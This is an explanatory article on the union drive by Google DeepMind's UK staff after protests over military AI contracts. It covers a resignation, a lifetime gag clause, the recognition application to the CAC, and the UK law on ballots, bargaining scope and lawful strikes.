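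Liguori first learned about Project Nimbus while on maternity leave during the war in Gaza. When she came back in August 2025, she wrote to her team asking how they could do "AI for good" without discussing it. A senior manager refused to put Nimbus on the agenda of a team meeting. She then shared news articles in internal channels, and she says those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a policy on "aggressive language". In April 2026 she signed the letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, and used sick leave and holiday until she resigned (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

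Liguori's main objection was that Google was giving up control. In Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google's complicity* (2026), she described a pattern of supplying the technology without restrictions while "giving away any monitoring power". The reported terms of the Israeli and American deals largely support her description. She also said an external consultancy had warned Google in advance that Nimbus could facilitate human rights violations, and had advised it not to supply AI tools. She joined two years after Google signed the contract and worked in an unrelated team, so she probably did not witness that warning first-hand.

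The changes the union wanted might not have persuaded her to stay. She had no military project to refuse, so a right to opt out of such work would have made little difference. Her objections also went well beyond military contracts. In her resignation letter, which Biddle quotes, she wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in present-day society would "definitely be a net evil".

### The lifelong ban on criticism

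Liguori's contract barred her from criticising the company for the rest of her life, and she broke that non-disparagement clause by speaking publicly. She told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading AI lab with such a restrictive clause. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), a second DeepMind researcher also resigned in October over military work, and colleagues in Britain began checking their own contracts, many finding the same clause.

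The Washington Post reported on the dispute on 3 November, after examining a contract and interviewing two employees. Dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the newspaper that even if a court would not enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

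A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. A spokesperson said that Google had also removed the restriction on former employees from its contracts for new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Staff wanted Google to amend existing contracts too, because a company can withdraw an assurance more easily than it can change a signed contract. Steinhorn reported that by 1 December Google was looking into amending them retroactively.

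These concessions mainly help former employees. Google did not say that current employees could criticise it in public, which may be one reason the union's supporters still speak to journalists anonymously. UK whistleblowing law gives current employees limited protection. An employer cannot use a contract to prevent a legally protected disclosure, such as a public-interest report of certain kinds of wrongdoing. But the law may not protect an employee's opinion that a lawful military contract is immoral.

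Liguori and her colleagues had won this concession within about two weeks, without a recognised union. Google gave up little, because it lost no customer and the clause was causing bad publicity. Employees told Steinhorn that the publicity had also made management more hesitant to oppose the union.

### Google's agreement with Prospect

Google meanwhile gave a different union access to its UK staff. Prospect, which represents engineers, scientists and other specialists, announced an agreement on 2 November that lets it approach them in person and online and hold recruitment sessions at offices including King's Cross. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) puts Google's UK workforce at more than 7,000. Prospect had signed a similar agreement with Meta in September.

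A legal right for unions to enter workplaces had come into force on 30 October under the Employment Rights Act 2025. If an employer and a union cannot agree on access, the CAC can set the terms, and an employer that keeps refusing can be fined up to £500,000. A Google spokesperson said the company had made the agreement "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement is therefore weak evidence that Google has become friendlier to unions.

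Access does not give Prospect a right to negotiate either. Prospect hopes to recruit enough members to seek recognition, and wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google rolls out AI. Seeking recognition could eventually put it in competition with the CWU and Unite. The CAC generally cannot accept an application if the employer already recognises another union for any of the same workers, so a recognition deal with Prospect could have blocked an application at DeepMind. Google has not announced any such deal.

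### The application of 12 November

On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied jointly to the CAC for recognition at DeepMind. WIRED, which saw the application, reported that the unions had met the company several times about voluntary recognition, and that staff left feeling Google was not taking them seriously. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarises WIRED's account. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had left the talks to its HR and labour relations staff, who treated them as an "administrative box-ticking exercise".

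Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and would take part constructively in the process. He said it had listened to employees who wanted a union and to those who opposed one. His statement does not contradict Chadfield's complaint, because Google could have attended every meeting and followed every rule without seriously considering recognition.

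The organisers emailed all UK staff the same day, urging them to vote in a ballot they expected in the coming months. They wrote that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They also hoped that employees of other AI labs in Britain, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would copy their approach.

Only the CAC can order the ballot. By early December there was no public sign that it had accepted the application, settled who would vote or set a date. Steinhorn's reference to an "upcoming" election reflects what the organisers expect.

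### How compulsory recognition works

The procedure comes from Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. After the employer has refused a written request, as Google did in May, it has four main stages:

1. **Application.** The CAC checks that the application is valid and that enough workers in the proposed bargaining unit are union members. Unions applying jointly must also show that they will cooperate with each other.
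2. **Bargaining unit.** The employer and the unions try to agree on which workers the unit should include. If they cannot, the CAC decides, and it must consider above all whether the unit is compatible with effective management.
3. **Ballot.** An independent body runs a secret vote of everyone in the unit, including non-members. If most of the workers are already members, the CAC can grant recognition without a vote, though it may still order one in some circumstances, for example in the interests of good industrial relations.
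4. **Outcome.** If the unions win, the CAC declares them recognised, and it can impose a bargaining procedure if the two sides fail to agree on one. If they lose, they generally cannot apply again for the same or substantially the same group for three years.

Timing matters because a union that forces an early vote and loses must wait three years to apply again, even if another military contract angers staff in the meantime.

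The second stage can also be slow. UTAW, the CWU's technology branch, was seeking recognition for the Wikimedia Foundation's UK staff in the same months, and the two sides could not agree whether managers belonged in the bargaining unit. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) says that the CAC scheduled a hearing on the question for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. A similar dispute at DeepMind could easily push a ballot into 2027.

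Published figures for DeepMind's proposed bargaining unit differ. WIRED reported that the application covered roughly 1,000 people in "product-focused roles", while Steinhorn wrote of 1,200 employees in the London office. Steinhorn may have counted people whom the application leaves out, or one of the figures may be out of date.

### The thresholds after April 2026

The unions applied under easier rules than those in force when the CAC listed their earlier Google UK case in November 2025. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), an official notice about the CAC's procedure, describes the changes that took effect on 6 April 2026. Unions no longer have to show that most workers in the unit would probably support recognition, so they do not need to collect a petition. They also now win a ballot with a simple majority of the votes cast, whereas previously at least 40% of the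 whole unit also had to vote yes.

The April changes kept the requirement that at least 10% of the unit be union members, but ministers can now set the threshold anywhere from 2% to 10%, according to A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar*. In a unit of 1,000, 10% is 100 members. The unions have not published their membership at DeepMind, but about 300 staff were reportedly seeking to join in April 2025, so the unions should meet the requirement easily.

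The end of the 40% rule matters more. In a unit of 1,000 workers, the unions would need the following numbers of yes votes:

| Workers who vote | Yes votes needed now | Yes votes needed under the 40% rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 201 | 400 |
| 600 | 301 | 400 |
| 800 | 401 | 401 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 501 |

At a turnout of about 80% or more, the two rules give the same result. Below that, the old rule in effect counted many abstentions as votes against. If 600 people voted and 350 said yes, the unions would win now but would have lost before April.

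The organisers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half of the office would vote and most of those would vote yes. In a unit of 1,200, they could meet both goals with 301 yes votes out of 601, whereas the old rule required 480. Google would still have to recognise the unions, but it would know that only a quarter of the office had voted for them and might doubt that many employees would support a strike. The organisers therefore have good reason to aim well above the legal minimum.

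### What Google would have to negotiate

Even a large victory would not oblige Google to negotiate over its military contracts. Under Schedule A1, compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that management's main legal argument is now that, because of this limit, the union could not bargain over which contracts and technologies staff work on.

Management is right about what the CAC can compel. The CAC could not order Google to negotiate over Project Nimbus, the weapons pledge, an ethics body or the right to refuse work on moral grounds. That right would change an employee's duties, which are not part of pay, hours or holidays.

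If management means that collective bargaining can never cover these subjects, its argument is wrong. Schedule A1 lets an employer and a union agree to negotiate over anything else they choose. Google could legally sign an agreement now that let researchers decline weapons work, or gave staff a seat on a committee that reviews military contracts, but it is choosing not to.

Compulsory recognition could still help the unions get such an agreement. They would meet management regularly and could offer to accept less on pay in return for concessions on ethics. A right to refuse certain projects might cost Google less than a large pay rise, especially if few people used it. Google has much less reason to give up a government customer in exchange for pay talks without a dispute.

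Recognition would also bring some rights outside the pay talks. An employer planning 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must consult the recognised union, which is relevant to the staff's demand for assurances about automation. The employer must also disclose information the union needs for bargaining, but only on subjects for which the union is recognised. The unions therefore could not use this right to obtain the text of the Pentagon agreement.

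Staff could seek consultation without winning recognition. The Central Arbitration Committee also handles applications for information and consultation arrangements under regulations from 2004. In a company with at least 50 employees, 2% of them (and no fewer than 15 people) can ask the employer to negotiate such an arrangement. If the talks fail, default rules require the employer to inform elected representatives about the likely development of its activities and to consult them on decisions likely to cause substantial changes in how work is organised.

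This route might at least get military work onto the agenda of a formal meeting, which Liguori could not do within her own team. However, the employer can withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business, and Google would probably say that this exception covered classified work. Google could also still go ahead with a contract after hearing the objections.

### Whether staff could strike over military contracts

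DeepMind employees do not need recognition to strike, but they may need a grievance other than the military contracts. A strike normally breaches the strikers' employment contracts, and a union that calls one can be sued unless the 1992 Act protects it. The Act protects the union only if it ballots its members and gives the employer notice, and if the strike is part of a "trade dispute". A trade dispute must relate wholly or mainly to subjects listed in the Act, which include terms and conditions, duties, dismissals, discipline and union recognition, but not the employer's choice of customers.

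In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union that opposed apartheid had threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, because the union was objecting to where the broadcast went and not to its members' terms of employment. For the same reason, a strike to make Google cancel Nimbus or the Pentagon agreement would probably not qualify as a trade dispute.

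Lord Denning, one of the judges in that case, suggested that if the union had first asked for a contract term letting staff refuse to take part in broadcasts to South Africa, a disagreement over that term might have been a trade dispute. The DeepMind staff's demand for a right to refuse work on moral grounds looks much like this, and would be their best basis for a lawful strike over ethics. But in 1982 Lord Cross, in the House of Lords, warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment terms just by insisting that the employer add a term on the subject to contracts.

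A court would therefore ask what a strike at DeepMind was mainly about. Google could cite WIRED's report that the organisers intend to demand that it withdraw from the US and Israeli contracts, and argue that the demand for the right to refuse was a pretext. The unions would have a stronger case if they wanted that right for its own sake and would end the strike once they had it. Their case would be stronger still if the strike were over pay or Google's refusal to recognise them, although neither would directly address the contracts.

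The "research strikes" that staff discussed in May raise the same difficulty. Employees who deliberately withhold their best work are probably breaching their contracts, even if they come to the office every day. Unless they had a ballot and a qualifying dispute, Google could discipline them if it could prove they were holding back.

### The researchers' leverage

The staff's strongest means of pressure may be that Google would struggle to replace them. Everyone Steinhorn interviewed thought the London office had unusual leverage, because few people have its researchers' skills and DeepMind's HR department worries a great deal about losing them. AI is also changing so fast that a new recruit's training might be out of date by the time it ended. Liguori added that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance.

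This leverage does not depend on bargaining law. If enough of the people who build Gemini told management they would leave over a contract, Google would have to weigh the contract's value against months of lost progress, even though the CAC could not have forced it to discuss the subject.

So far, though, they have not used that leverage on a large scale. Five people reportedly resigned in 2025 and two more in October 2026, and Google kept both contracts. A company can manage without a few researchers, even very good ones, and each resignation removes a critic from the office. Liguori had worked on the electricity grid, so her departure did not directly slow Gemini. Many of the researchers are also well paid and may hold company shares, which makes leaving expensive. Those who want to work on the most advanced models without supporting the military have few places to go, because OpenAI and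 other large companies have also signed classified agreements.

A union could make the threat more credible by organising many people to act together. That is a better reason for these employees to want one than the legal right to bargain over holidays. They may not have long to organise. Employees told Steinhorn they wanted to unionise now, before AI can do enough of their work for companies to claim that researchers are replaceable too.
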